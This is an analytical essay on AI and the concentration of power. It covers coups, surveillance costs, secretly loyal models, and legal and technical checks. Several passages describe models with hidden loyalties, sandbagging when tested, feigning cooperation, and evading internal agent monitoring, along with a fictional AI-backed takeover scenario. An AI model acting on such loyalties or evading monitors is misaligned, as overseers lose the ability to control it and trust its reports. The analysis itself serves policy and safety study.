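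Many people obeyed, and generals tried to carry out most of the orders, according to the same article. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years in prison, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). The national police chief refused to arrest lawmakers but sent officers to block the Assembly, and he was sentenced to 12 years, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026 and has appealed. Human refusal is therefore an unreliable check, but refusals by a few people in key positions were enough to slow an operation that many others supported.

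Refusal can also spread. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on AI and civilian control of the military, cites research showing that military units are influenced by signs of who is in control and whom others will support. A unit that hears of delays elsewhere may decide to wait. Copies of one AI model would not need to watch one another, and would probably all respond to an order in much the same way. A plot could fail at once if the developer had trained the model to refuse, but if the developer had trained it to obey the president, there might be no one in the chain of command to act as Colonel Kim did.

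An automated system might have stopped the helicopters too, since a simple rule requiring a stated purpose would have been enough. But someone could have changed that rule a week earlier without telling anyone in the control room why.

### How much of the work AI can do

Much of the evidence that AI can replace people comes from office work. More than 60 per cent of US federal employees use AI daily, according to *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden changes to AI models. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says that frontier models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and help choose targets. Most of this work still ends with a person who can object.

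Repression does not always need such capable systems. Moscow introduced Sfera, a facial recognition system, so that metro passengers could pay more easily. Sania and colleagues report that by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Previous protesters also described being arrested ahead of public holidays, when they had planned nothing. In Xinjiang, Chinese police collected data with advanced image recognition but relied partly on simple rules to decide whom to detain. In both cases, police officers still had to make the arrests.

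Replacing those officers, or soldiers, with AI remains a forecast. The fullest argument that it could happen is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. *AI-Enabled Coups* estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run between 1 billion and 10 billion copies of such an AI, if each needed no more computation than a human brain. It also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour to operate and could eventually cost less than $1. The researchers said in April 2025 that all this required AI far beyond the systems of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, but no army is known to have replaced its infantry with robots.

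Automating only part of the military could still be dangerous. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A ruler might therefore need to automate only the units around the capital.

The premise that AI follows its controllers is partly established. Developers already train models to refuse some tasks and perform others, and Chinese developers train theirs to avoid politically sensitive answers. But their control is imperfect. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 sometimes consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering political questions, and xAI said it had not intended this. Claude models have also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A ruler who wanted an obedient AI army would also face the risk of such unexpected behaviour.

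The industry is concentrated today, but that may not last. Davidson and colleagues noted in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the ranking on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. They expect fewer leading projects in future because training costs are rising, AI that improves AI could give one company a growing lead, and governments might merge projects for security. All three are reasonable guesses, though several companies have so far kept competing despite high costs.

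### The cost of watching every camera

The price of surveillance is easier to work out. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the host, Dwarkesh Patel, assumes that the United States has 100 million security cameras and that an AI model looks at one image from each of them every ten seconds. That is 360 images an hour. Each image takes about 1,000 tokens, the small units in which models process text and pictures. In March 2026 a fairly good open-weight model cost 10 cents per million tokens. The yearly cost is

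cameras × images per hour × 8,760 hours × tokens per image × price per token

With these figures, the total is 100 million × 360 × 8,760 × 1,000 × $0.0000001, or about $31.5 billion, which Patel rounds to $30 billion. He also assumes that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year.

| Price per million tokens | 100 million cameras, per year | One million cameras, per year |
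|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $31.5 billion | $315 million |
| $0.01 | $3.15 billion | $31.5 million |
| $0.001 | $315 million | $3.15 million |

The right-hand column may be more worrying, because a government that wants to control its capital need not watch the whole country. At the March 2026 price, it could already have processed the footage from a million cameras for less than many countries spend on one fighter squadron.

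For comparison, if one guard can watch 20 screens, watching 100 million cameras would take five million guards at any moment, or about 21 million working 40 hours a week each. At $40,000 a year each, they would cost $840 billion a year. The AI system needs no guards and costs about 4 per cent as much. The guards would also make up roughly one in eight American workers, and any of them could leak what they saw or look away when a friend walked past.

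The sum does not include the cost of connecting the cameras, moving and storing the video, or matching faces to names. Private owners control many of the cameras, so the state would have to buy, request or demand access. If the model processed an image every second instead of every ten seconds, the bill at the March 2026 price would rise to $315 billion. If prices fell, a government might well spend the savings on closer surveillance.

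Mistakes would also create work, because a model that wrongly flagged one image in a million would produce about 864,000 false alarms a day, and somebody would have to check them. But a government that mainly wants to frighten people can tolerate many errors. The cost of looking at the pictures once made mass surveillance impossible. The calculation shows that this cost is becoming a weak protection, though it doesn't show that mass surveillance is inevitable.

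### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues describe three conditions that would make it easier for a small group to seize power with advanced AI. Each could help a government that controlled a company, or a company that wanted to control a government.

#### AI loyal to an institution's leaders

An institution's leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey them. A government could get such systems by making obedience a condition of its contracts. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president orders AI for the whole executive branch and demands that it put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks on whether they are legal. Officials resign and newspapers protest, but the president goes ahead, and the company needs only to supply the systems as ordered.

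Requiring the AI to follow the law would help, but it would leave some hard cases. In another scenario, a military trains robots to obey both the law and the head of state without telling them which takes priority. Yoon's orders would have created this difficulty. South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law in an emergency, and the Constitutional Court did not rule his declaration illegal until April 2025, but Colonel Kim and the military lawyers had to act within hours. A cautious model might have refused the order, or it might have concluded that a colonel should not question a president.

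A company's leaders could use the same kind of system inside their own firm. Today they depend on engineers who can resign, talk to journalists or report a crime. Microsoft's employees, for example, protested for months about its work for the Israeli military before the company cut off some services. If AI ran those services on the chief executive's instructions, there would be fewer employees to protest, and fewer for a regulator to ask whether the company was deceiving the state.

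#### Hidden loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that serves a particular party's interests without disclosing this to its users, operators or auditors. That party could be a state, a company or one executive. The loyalty might appear only in a narrow situation, or the model might constantly look for ways to help that party. Researchers have built the narrow kind into small experimental models, and auditors who could only question those models failed to detect it. Nobody has shown that the broader kind is possible with current methods.

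Grok's use of Musk's views in 2025 suggests how secret loyalty might look from outside. Users had not been told that the owner's opinions might influence an answer, and they could not have detected it from the answer alone. If xAI's explanation is true, however, this was not secret loyalty in the full sense, because nobody intended it.

A government could ask a developer to build a hidden preference into a model, but it might not need to. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that in the United States the executive branch tests models and also controls export licences, antitrust cases and contracts that the developers want. That branch has good reason to look for a model that favours a foreign power or its own developer, but much less reason to look for one that favours the president. Without being asked, a developer could guess what the testers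 would like and train its model accordingly, as firms in other regulated industries learn to do. Outsiders could hardly see this kind of cooperation.

The same tests protect a government from the company. When an official asks a model for policy options, the model has to list one first, and it also selects much of the evidence. A developer whose model slightly favoured the developer's interests in thousands of ministries could have more influence than any lobbyist. The Foundation for American Innovation imagines a military model that overlooks intelligence incriminating the person it secretly serves. A state that refused to inspect models, for fear of influencing them, would be exposed to such manipulation.

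Davidson and colleagues worry most about the point at which AI systems build their successors. An executive could then tell one generation of models to pass a hidden loyalty on to the next, and eventually to the models that an army buys. Military auditors might examine those models carefully and still miss a loyalty introduced several generations earlier. This remains a forecast, and researchers may develop better auditing tools before the danger arises.

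#### Exclusive access to powerful AI

Even an AI system with no special loyalty can give its users an advantage if nobody else can use it. A government could demand access on national security grounds and ask the developer to keep the model from everyone else. The 30 days of pre-release access under the June 2026 order are a mild form of this. The access is meant to protect computer networks, but an agency that learns of software flaws a month early could also use that time to exploit them. An export order like the one that took Anthropic's models offline would go further if it exempted the security services, because they could keep using models that others could not.

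Companies have an advantage because they use models internally for months before releasing them. Davidson and colleagues note that if AI greatly accelerated research, a delay of a few months would create an enormous gap in capability. A chief executive could also demand a version without safeguards or monitoring, and employees would find it hard to stop this. If AI did most of the research, few employees would need to know how capable the newest model was.

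A company with such a lead could look for weaknesses in election law, plan a campaign of persuasion or break into military computers. Hacking would be especially useful against an automated army because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes, a cyber-attack can give the attacker control of the enemy's weapons, not just destroy them. No company is known to have tried any of this, and today's armed forces still consist mostly of people, who can't be hacked.

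The three conditions reinforce one another. An executive with exclusive access to the best model could use it to build secret loyalties into other models, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately underperform when anyone else tested it. The danger would therefore grow quickly if a company or government gained one of these advantages without others noticing.

### Would the models refuse?

AI developers could train models to behave more like Colonel Kim. Patel argues that models should have a robust morality of their own, and gives two examples of people whose refusals changed history. East German border guards did not fire on the crowds in 1989. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged in 1983 that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. If he had trusted it, he might have helped start a nuclear war.

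A model that reliably refused illegal orders would be better protection than most officers, because a ruler could not threaten its family or offer it a promotion. But the developer decides what the model refuses, and can change that in the next version. Patel acknowledges that people who admire one model's refusals may regard another's as dangerous disobedience. A government that disliked a model's principles could buy a different model or put pressure on the developer. The D.C. Circuit has already accepted Claude's built-in restrictions as part of the case for excluding Anthropic from defence work, so a company can lose contracts because of what its model refuses to do.

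*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that authoritarian rulers cannot rely on AI agents either, because the agents cannot feel fear and no court can imprison them. It concludes that machine loyalty will be "no loyalty at all" in human terms. This is a fair warning to rulers, but it is less reassuring for everyone else. Kim asked what the flight was for and refused for a reason, whereas an AI system that broke down or pursued some goal of its own might stop a coup one day and attack a hospital the next.

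Governments could also keep people in the chain of command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) discusses whether weapons controlled by AI can leave room for human disobedience, and predicts that military leaders will prefer faster and cheaper machines. Even when a human check stays in place, it can become a formality, because people with a quota and only seconds for each decision have little chance to refuse. The Israeli army said that analysts reviewed the targets suggested by Lavender, an AI system it used in Gaza. Investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues found that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that it was male, although the system had an error rate of around 10 per cent.

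The premise that models will obey orders is therefore less certain than it first appears, but the danger remains. How serious it is depends on whether outsiders can find out which orders a model would refuse, and whether the government can quietly change which ones it refuses.

### Rivals and open-weight models

If several companies have equally good models and a ruler controls only one of those companies, opponents could use the others' models to find illegal orders, repair hacked systems or check a rival company's model for hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues accept that wide access would make it much harder for a small group to seize power. Competition therefore makes the argument about exclusive access much weaker, unless the government can put the same pressure on every company at once.

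Refusal by AI developers helps much less against surveillance. Patel's calculation uses an open-weight model, so a government could analyze camera footage even if every leading developer refused to help. He expects open-weight models to match the best models of a year earlier, and a ruler who only wants descriptions of video does not need the newest one. This risk therefore does not depend on only a few companies making the best AI. The government would still need cameras and computing power, so camera companies and cloud providers might be in a better position to refuse than the model's developer.

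Criminals and hostile states can also obtain open-weight models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widely shared AI is automatically safe. It adds that anyone who predicts disaster from concentration also has to explain why courts, rivals and other safeguards would fail. In South Korea, soldiers' refusals gave the legislature time to act, and the courts then removed the president. A ruler who replaced soldiers with loyal AI would still have to overcome the legislature and the courts, though court rulings would be easier to ignore without soldiers who might hesitate to defy them.

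### Could a state seize a developer?

A government that seized an AI developer could probably keep running its existing models, but it would need the researchers to build better ones, and many of them could leave. Their ability to refuse makes nationalization difficult, but only as long as human researchers are necessary. Researchers increasingly use frontier models to help build the next ones. If they eventually automate most of their own work this way, a government could seize a developer and let most of its staff leave.

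But a government that took over automated researchers would face a new difficulty, because the developer would have trained them and officials would have to check that they were really following new instructions. A model might appear to cooperate while doing poor work, or build its successor around the developer's values instead of the government's. Developers already struggle to check their own models for such behaviour, and they know far more about them than government officials would. The government could use a rival company's models to do the checking, but then it would depend on that company.

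A developer that feared seizure might train its models in advance to resist whoever took control of them. This would be risky. It would confirm the Defense Department's fear that a supplier might sabotage its own product, and a model that resisted an unjust government might also resist a legitimate court. A government that discovered such a plan could shut down the data centres, but then neither it nor the company could use the technology.

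Officials would probably find it easier to pressure people, as the Nazi government did with Hugo Junkers, than to outwit machines. In an automated company, the most useful people to pressure would be the few who can approve changes to the model's training. Each is harder to replace because there are so few, but the government also needs to frighten or win over fewer people.

On present evidence, a government that suddenly seized an AI company would get its existing model but run a serious risk of falling behind. Quiet control through the company's leaders is the more likely danger because it would keep the staff and the appearance of a private business. The claims that automation will make a hostile takeover easy and that well-trained models would defeat one are both forecasts.

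### When a state has good reasons

A government may need some control over AI because other people could use it to attack hospitals, power grids or the state itself. It must also be able to rely on what it buys. Patel strongly criticises the treatment of Anthropic, but says he would probably have refused to use its models if he were defence secretary. Stratechery's *Anthropic* calls the company's concerns legitimate but its position intolerable. If models can have hidden loyalties, somebody has to inspect them with enough access to find those loyalties.

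These reasons support particular powers, such as testing a model's ability to hack or stopping someone from using it to build a weapon, but not all of them support a power to decide whom the model obeys. Patel prefers laws against destructive uses to broad control of the technology, because a ruler could stretch terms like "catastrophic risk" or "threats to national security" to cover almost anything. His warning fits the threats against Anthropic, in which officials used security powers to win a dispute over contract terms. But if a single use could kill thousands of people, laws that apply only to harmful uses may come too late, so some control before release is hard to avoid.

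The most extreme response would be to put all frontier AI into one secure government project. This could keep dangerous models away from terrorists and stop companies from racing one another. Davidson and colleagues illustrate the risk with a fictional project that starts in 2030. The government chooses Nathan Reeves to lead it, and he gradually replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he makes later models secretly loyal to himself. The armed forces start using those models. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House because he believes this will prevent a war, and by then nobody else is in a position to refuse.

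## What keeps governments and firms independent of each other

Real governments and companies, unlike the fictional Nathan Reeves, still face laws, auditors, rival suppliers and employees who can refuse. Each check weakens only some levers, and most have already failed somewhere.

### Laws on purchasing and emergency powers

A statute can protect a company that is unwilling to sue the government. In March 2026, Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act in response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It would have stopped agencies from blacklisting firms that refuse to deploy high-risk technology in ways that could harm Americans. A House committee rejected it 25 to 16, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026).

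Existing law gives suppliers some protection. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) explains that the 2018 supply-chain law normally requires 30 days' notice before an exclusion. Officials must also consult a federal council on supply-chain security and weigh a list of factors about the product before issuing the broadest orders. The Defense Department used a narrower power against Anthropic, along with the exception for urgent cases. The notice requirement does little to protect suppliers if officials can skip it whenever they call a case urgent.

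Congress has a better chance of adding limits through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill it passes every year. The 2026 act contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed up its adoption, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its June 2026 draft of the 2027 act. The draft would require military AI systems to let human operators supervise and stop them, and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

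The draft would also ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association found the draft's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in several Democratic senators' own bills. Another part would limit the Pentagon's ownership stakes in private companies and create a board to oversee those stakes, according to Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*. That would make it harder for the Pentagon to become a part-owner of its suppliers, but the Commerce Department holds the government's stake in Intel.

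The draft has weaknesses even on weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Pentagon policy has used for years without clearly defining it. The administration's budget request includes a two-thirds cut to the office that would test the systems. ARI's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* points out that the House draft also lacked stronger rules on human oversight. The House passed its version on 22 July, and the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. Negotiators often drop provisions that only one chamber wanted, and none of these limits binds anyone until Congress passes the bill and the president signs it.

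The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require large AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of this kind, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation.

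Leicht supports the bill because it would make officials hesitate to act on their own. He also warns against waiting for a crisis, when Congress tends to give the president more power, as it did with the Patriot Act after the September 2001 attacks. The bill's definition would give a company more grounds for argument than the export rules gave Anthropic in June. But a secretary who wanted to punish a developer would have a new way to take its models off the market, and would need only a plausible danger to do so. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the bill does little about an agency that uses AI against citizens under a bad law.

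Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

### Outside evaluators

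An independent evaluator gives officials a source of information other than the company, and can contradict an official who exaggerates a danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed evaluators would assess developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. An evaluator would have a reason to be strict, because it would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the flaw and the developer had ignored its advice.

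Outsiders have already found problems inside a leading AI developer, though the developer had chosen to let them in. In 2026 OpenAI gave two researchers, from the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research, three weeks of deep access to the system that monitors its internal AI agents. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that an agent could avoid the monitoring in several ways, and that some training runs had no monitoring when the tests began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run of its most capable models.

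Leicht hopes that evaluators will become better than the NSA at testing models, so that intelligence agencies can no longer argue that only they have the expertise. This is plausible for most risks but less so for hacking, because the NSA's tests are classified and an outsider could hardly show that its own were better.

Evaluators can come to serve the companies they check. Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it, and approved accounts that hid large debts. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by requiring evaluators to be independent of the AI industry. Independence from the government would be harder to secure, because the Commerce Department would issue and revoke evaluators' licences. Officials who disliked a developer's politics could favour evaluators who shared their view.

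State governments could provide a second opinion on AI developers. The Illinois legislature has passed a bill that requires independent audits of them, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. But the FRONTIER Act would override new state rules on auditing and incident reports. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to this and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Some in the industry called the audits and data sharing in an earlier draft too aggressive, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The objection to data sharing has some merit, because a model could be stolen from any evaluator with deep access to it.

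### More than one supplier

A government that can change suppliers has less reason to protect the one it has. In the earlier example of the ministry that rents its computing, making its records easier to move reduced the most the supplier could charge by 15 million a year. Over a three-year contract, the ministry could spend up to 45 million on this and still break even. It would also be freer to investigate the supplier.

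Defence officials already seek backup suppliers for weapons. The House defence bill seeks second suppliers for several critical munitions because few companies make solid rocket motors, according to the House Armed Services Committee Democrats. The Senate draft would make contractors justify restrictions on technical data, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2027 NDAA Executive Summary*. Another company may need that data to repair or replace a system. A useful backup AI model would have to handle some of the agency's real work every month, because the agency cannot know whether the model will cope if it has never used it.

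Some functions may be too important to leave to any supplier. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a defence-bill provision that reserves a function for federal employees and the armed forces. The provision apparently stops companies from owning a planned missile defence system and renting it to the Pentagon, an arrangement that had raised fears that they might switch it off. According to the article, the bill did nothing about similar arrangements for surveillance and targeting.

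Having several suppliers protects the government much better than it protects citizens. The Defense Department could exclude Anthropic without giving up frontier models because it also had agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Having many customers, as Anthropic did, gives a company similar protection. The government's suppliers may share a weakness, though, because many rely on the same chips and a few cloud companies.

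### Whether rivals can refuse together

In the two-firm example, both companies accept a demand although they would be better off if both refused. They could agree to refuse, but American competition law may forbid this, because the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade.

The nearest precedent involved lawyers in Washington, D.C., whom the city paid to defend poor people. In 1983 about a hundred of them jointly stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did within about two weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that this was an illegal boycott, even though higher fees might have given defendants better lawyers. A good purpose is not always a defence. In 1978 the Court had also rejected engineers' argument that their agreement not to compete on price protected public safety.

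AI developers that jointly refused to help with mass surveillance would have a better case, because they would not be trying to raise prices. They could cite *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which the Court protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. But those boycotters were customers, whereas the developers compete with one another. A court might weigh the benefits of the developers' agreement against the harm to competition, and few company lawyers would promise a good result. The Justice Department, which enforces the Sherman Act, is also part of the government whose demand the developers would be refusing. The Defense Production Act lets the president shield some agreements between competitors, but that helps only when the president wants the agreement.

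Companies may lawfully lobby and go to court together. The D.C. Circuit listed fifteen outside briefs in support of Anthropic, including one from four technology trade associations, though no rival AI developer was listed in its own name. Each company can also announce its own limits and let others follow. In July 2020, after China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, Facebook, Google and Twitter separately said, within about a day of one another, that they had paused responses to data requests from the Hong Kong authorities.

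Congress could make it safer for developers to refuse government demands jointly by exempting such refusals from the Sherman Act. A broad exemption would be dangerous because all the leading developers could then together deny the army a lawful product, which is the collective veto that the government's supporters fear. Limiting the exemption to demands that no statute authorises would avoid most of that danger. The narrower exemption would also have covered Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors.

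### Publishing what governments ask for

Google began publishing counts of government requests in 2010, and many other companies followed. Publishing these counts weakens secrecy because customers and rivals can see when demands rise. But American law lets companies report national security orders only in broad bands, such as 0 to 499, so a reader cannot tell whether a company received one order or several hundred. Twitter sued to publish exact figures and lost on appeal in 2023.

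Informal requests may not appear in these counts. A law could require officials to record each request that a company remove lawful speech or change a model's answers, and to publish it after a delay. If companies also published the requests they received, any request that only one side had listed would be worth investigating. Officials could still make a request by phone and not record it, but that would break the law.

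Publicity can also spread a threat, as it did with Carr's podcast remarks, so publishing a demand works best when someone who reads about it can challenge it.

### What employees can stop

In the spring of 2018, about 4,000 Google employees, roughly one in twenty, signed a letter asking the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

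The employees changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir. Google's managers became less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 the company dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against its cloud contract with Israel. In February 2025 it removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. This argument is reasonable for some military work, but it hardly explains dropping a promise to avoid surveillance that violates international norms.

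Employees tried again during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. By 27 February 2026, more than 300 people at Google and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed an open letter asking their leaders to support Anthropic's two restrictions. OpenAI still signed its own agreement that night, but critics, including staff, later got it to add the surveillance clause. Employees of both companies, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In April, about 600 Google employees asked the company to refuse classified military work. According to news reports, Google agreed around the same time to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose.

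The 2018 protest probably worked better because the contract was small and Google could give it up without losing much. By 2026 the Pentagon was a more important customer, and rivals had already accepted its terms. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes a coalition of researchers across companies who would refuse certain work wherever they were employed. It argues that individual pledges would avoid the competition problem that companies face, and that the researchers' salaries show how much bargaining power they have. The coalition would address the main weakness of the Google protests, which was that the work moved to another company, but it would stop working if AI took over most of the research.

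### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

A company's owners can decide whether its managers may refuse a government when refusing would lose money. According to Fortune, Anthropic's 26 October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public gives outside shareholders almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. Through a company of their own, the seven co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote.

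This structure mainly protects the company from its shareholders. Investors who wanted Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms could not replace the board, and a buyer friendly to the government could not gain control by buying shares, which is how Durov lost control of VKontakte. It protects much less against other forms of government pressure. An export order applies regardless of who owns the company, and the Ullstein family was forced to sell its publishing house even though it owned every share.

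The structure also gives a government fewer people to pressure. The founders' control ends if their number in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. Officials could end it by driving out five of the seven, through prosecutions or attractive job offers, without seizing anything. The trust would still elect most of the board, and its power has no end date, but the company can amend the arrangement. The founders' control is also a risk, because outside shareholders could not remove founders who wanted to help a government repress people.

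A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions on its restructuring in 2025. Those conditions give officials outside the federal government some power over the company, which could protect the public from its managers or become another way for government to pressure the company.

### Rules trained into the models

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that an AI agent should refuse to break certain laws even when the person in charge tells it to. Forethought recommends this approach for government systems but lists unsettled questions, such as which laws should count and how sure a model must be that an action is illegal. It also suggests a narrower rule, that a model must not help to undermine the constitutional order. This rule would be easier to agree on, but a model might struggle to recognise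 a coup from one small task, such as planning a helicopter route.

Developers have published similar rules. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, whether courts or elections can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. OpenAI's Model Spec says the company's models should never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance. Publishing such rules makes it easier for outsiders to accuse a company of breaking them.

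There is much less evidence that models follow these rules under pressure. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people and language models carry out tasks, such as reporting a dice roll, for someone who could gain money by cheating. When the instructions plainly called for cheating, the models obeyed far more often than the people did. The models are now old, and lying about a dice roll is very different from helping a coup, but the result is a reason not to assume that a machine will be at least as scrupulous as a clerk. Forethought considers it insufficient to rely on current ways of measuring whether models are lawful or resist manipulation.

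The published rules may also not cover the model that matters most, the one a government uses. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general models and allows for specialised ones that don't fully fit it. A government could ask for a version without the rule against helping anyone seize power, and citizens reading the public document would not know. An outside evaluator with a security clearance could give the same illegal orders to the public and government versions and compare how often each refused. Publishing only the difference in refusal rates would reveal little about military operations.

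### Records of classified use

Anthropic could not see what the Defense Department asked Claude to do, so it could not have known whether officials broke its two restrictions. Forethought notes that government contracts often require the supplier to keep no data. An agency has good reason to insist on this, because a company that stored military questions would become an obvious target for spies. But the supplier must then trust the customer to obey the contract's limits.

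If the government logged its own use of AI, others could check that use. Forethought recommends comprehensive logs and wants them to count as federal records, which agencies may not destroy at will. Software could flag suspicious entries to a court or a congressional committee. Forethought also wants more staff for the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, and protection for whistleblowers who speak to Congress about secret programmes.

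To be useful in an investigation, each log entry would need to show who gave the instruction, which version of the model received it, and what the model did. The system could also give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated partly from the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing an old entry would then invalidate every later fingerprint, and an inspector with a separate copy of the latest one could detect the change. With such records, AI could make officials easier to audit than they were when they gave orders by telephone.

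Logging fails if officials can use a model outside the logged system, or if nobody independent reads the entries. Russia's interception system had the first problem because its rules forbade keeping a record of interceptions. The United States has had trouble with independent oversight. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside agencies. A judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them. If the only person reading a log were an official the president could dismiss, the log would be a weak check on the president.

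*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would impose new reporting requirements on large AI contractors. The requirements would help the Pentagon understand what it buys, but Congress would not learn from them how the Pentagon uses it.

### Who gains from each check

Most checks that weaken one party strengthen another.

| Check | Whose power it limits | Who gains power |
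|---|---|---|
| Notice before an exclusion | The government's | Suppliers, including careless ones |
| Emergency orders against models | Developers' | The commerce secretary |
| Licensed evaluators | Developers' | Evaluators and the office that licenses them |
| Several suppliers | Each supplier's | The government as a buyer |
| Joint refusal | The government's | The companies that agree to refuse |
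| Founders' control | Shareholders' | A few executives |
| Rules in models | Users', including officials' | The developer that writes the rules |
| Logs of government use | Agencies' | Whoever can read the logs |

A country can limit these side effects by giving related powers to different people. If Congress writes the rules a government model must follow, the developer trains it and an outside evaluator tests it, none of them can secretly change whom the model obeys. This arrangement is slow, and Forethought concedes that safeguards could delay adoption while rival countries move ahead. It therefore prefers measures that reduce capability only slightly. By that standard, logs and backup suppliers look better than requiring a committee to approve each use.

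A delay could be deadly if a model were helping people attack hospitals, so officials need some power to act before a hearing. Congress could let an emergency order take effect at once but lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. The government could then respond quickly to a real danger, and a company would not have to wait months for a judge to review the order. Under this rule, the June export order could have lasted its 18 days only if a judge had extended it.
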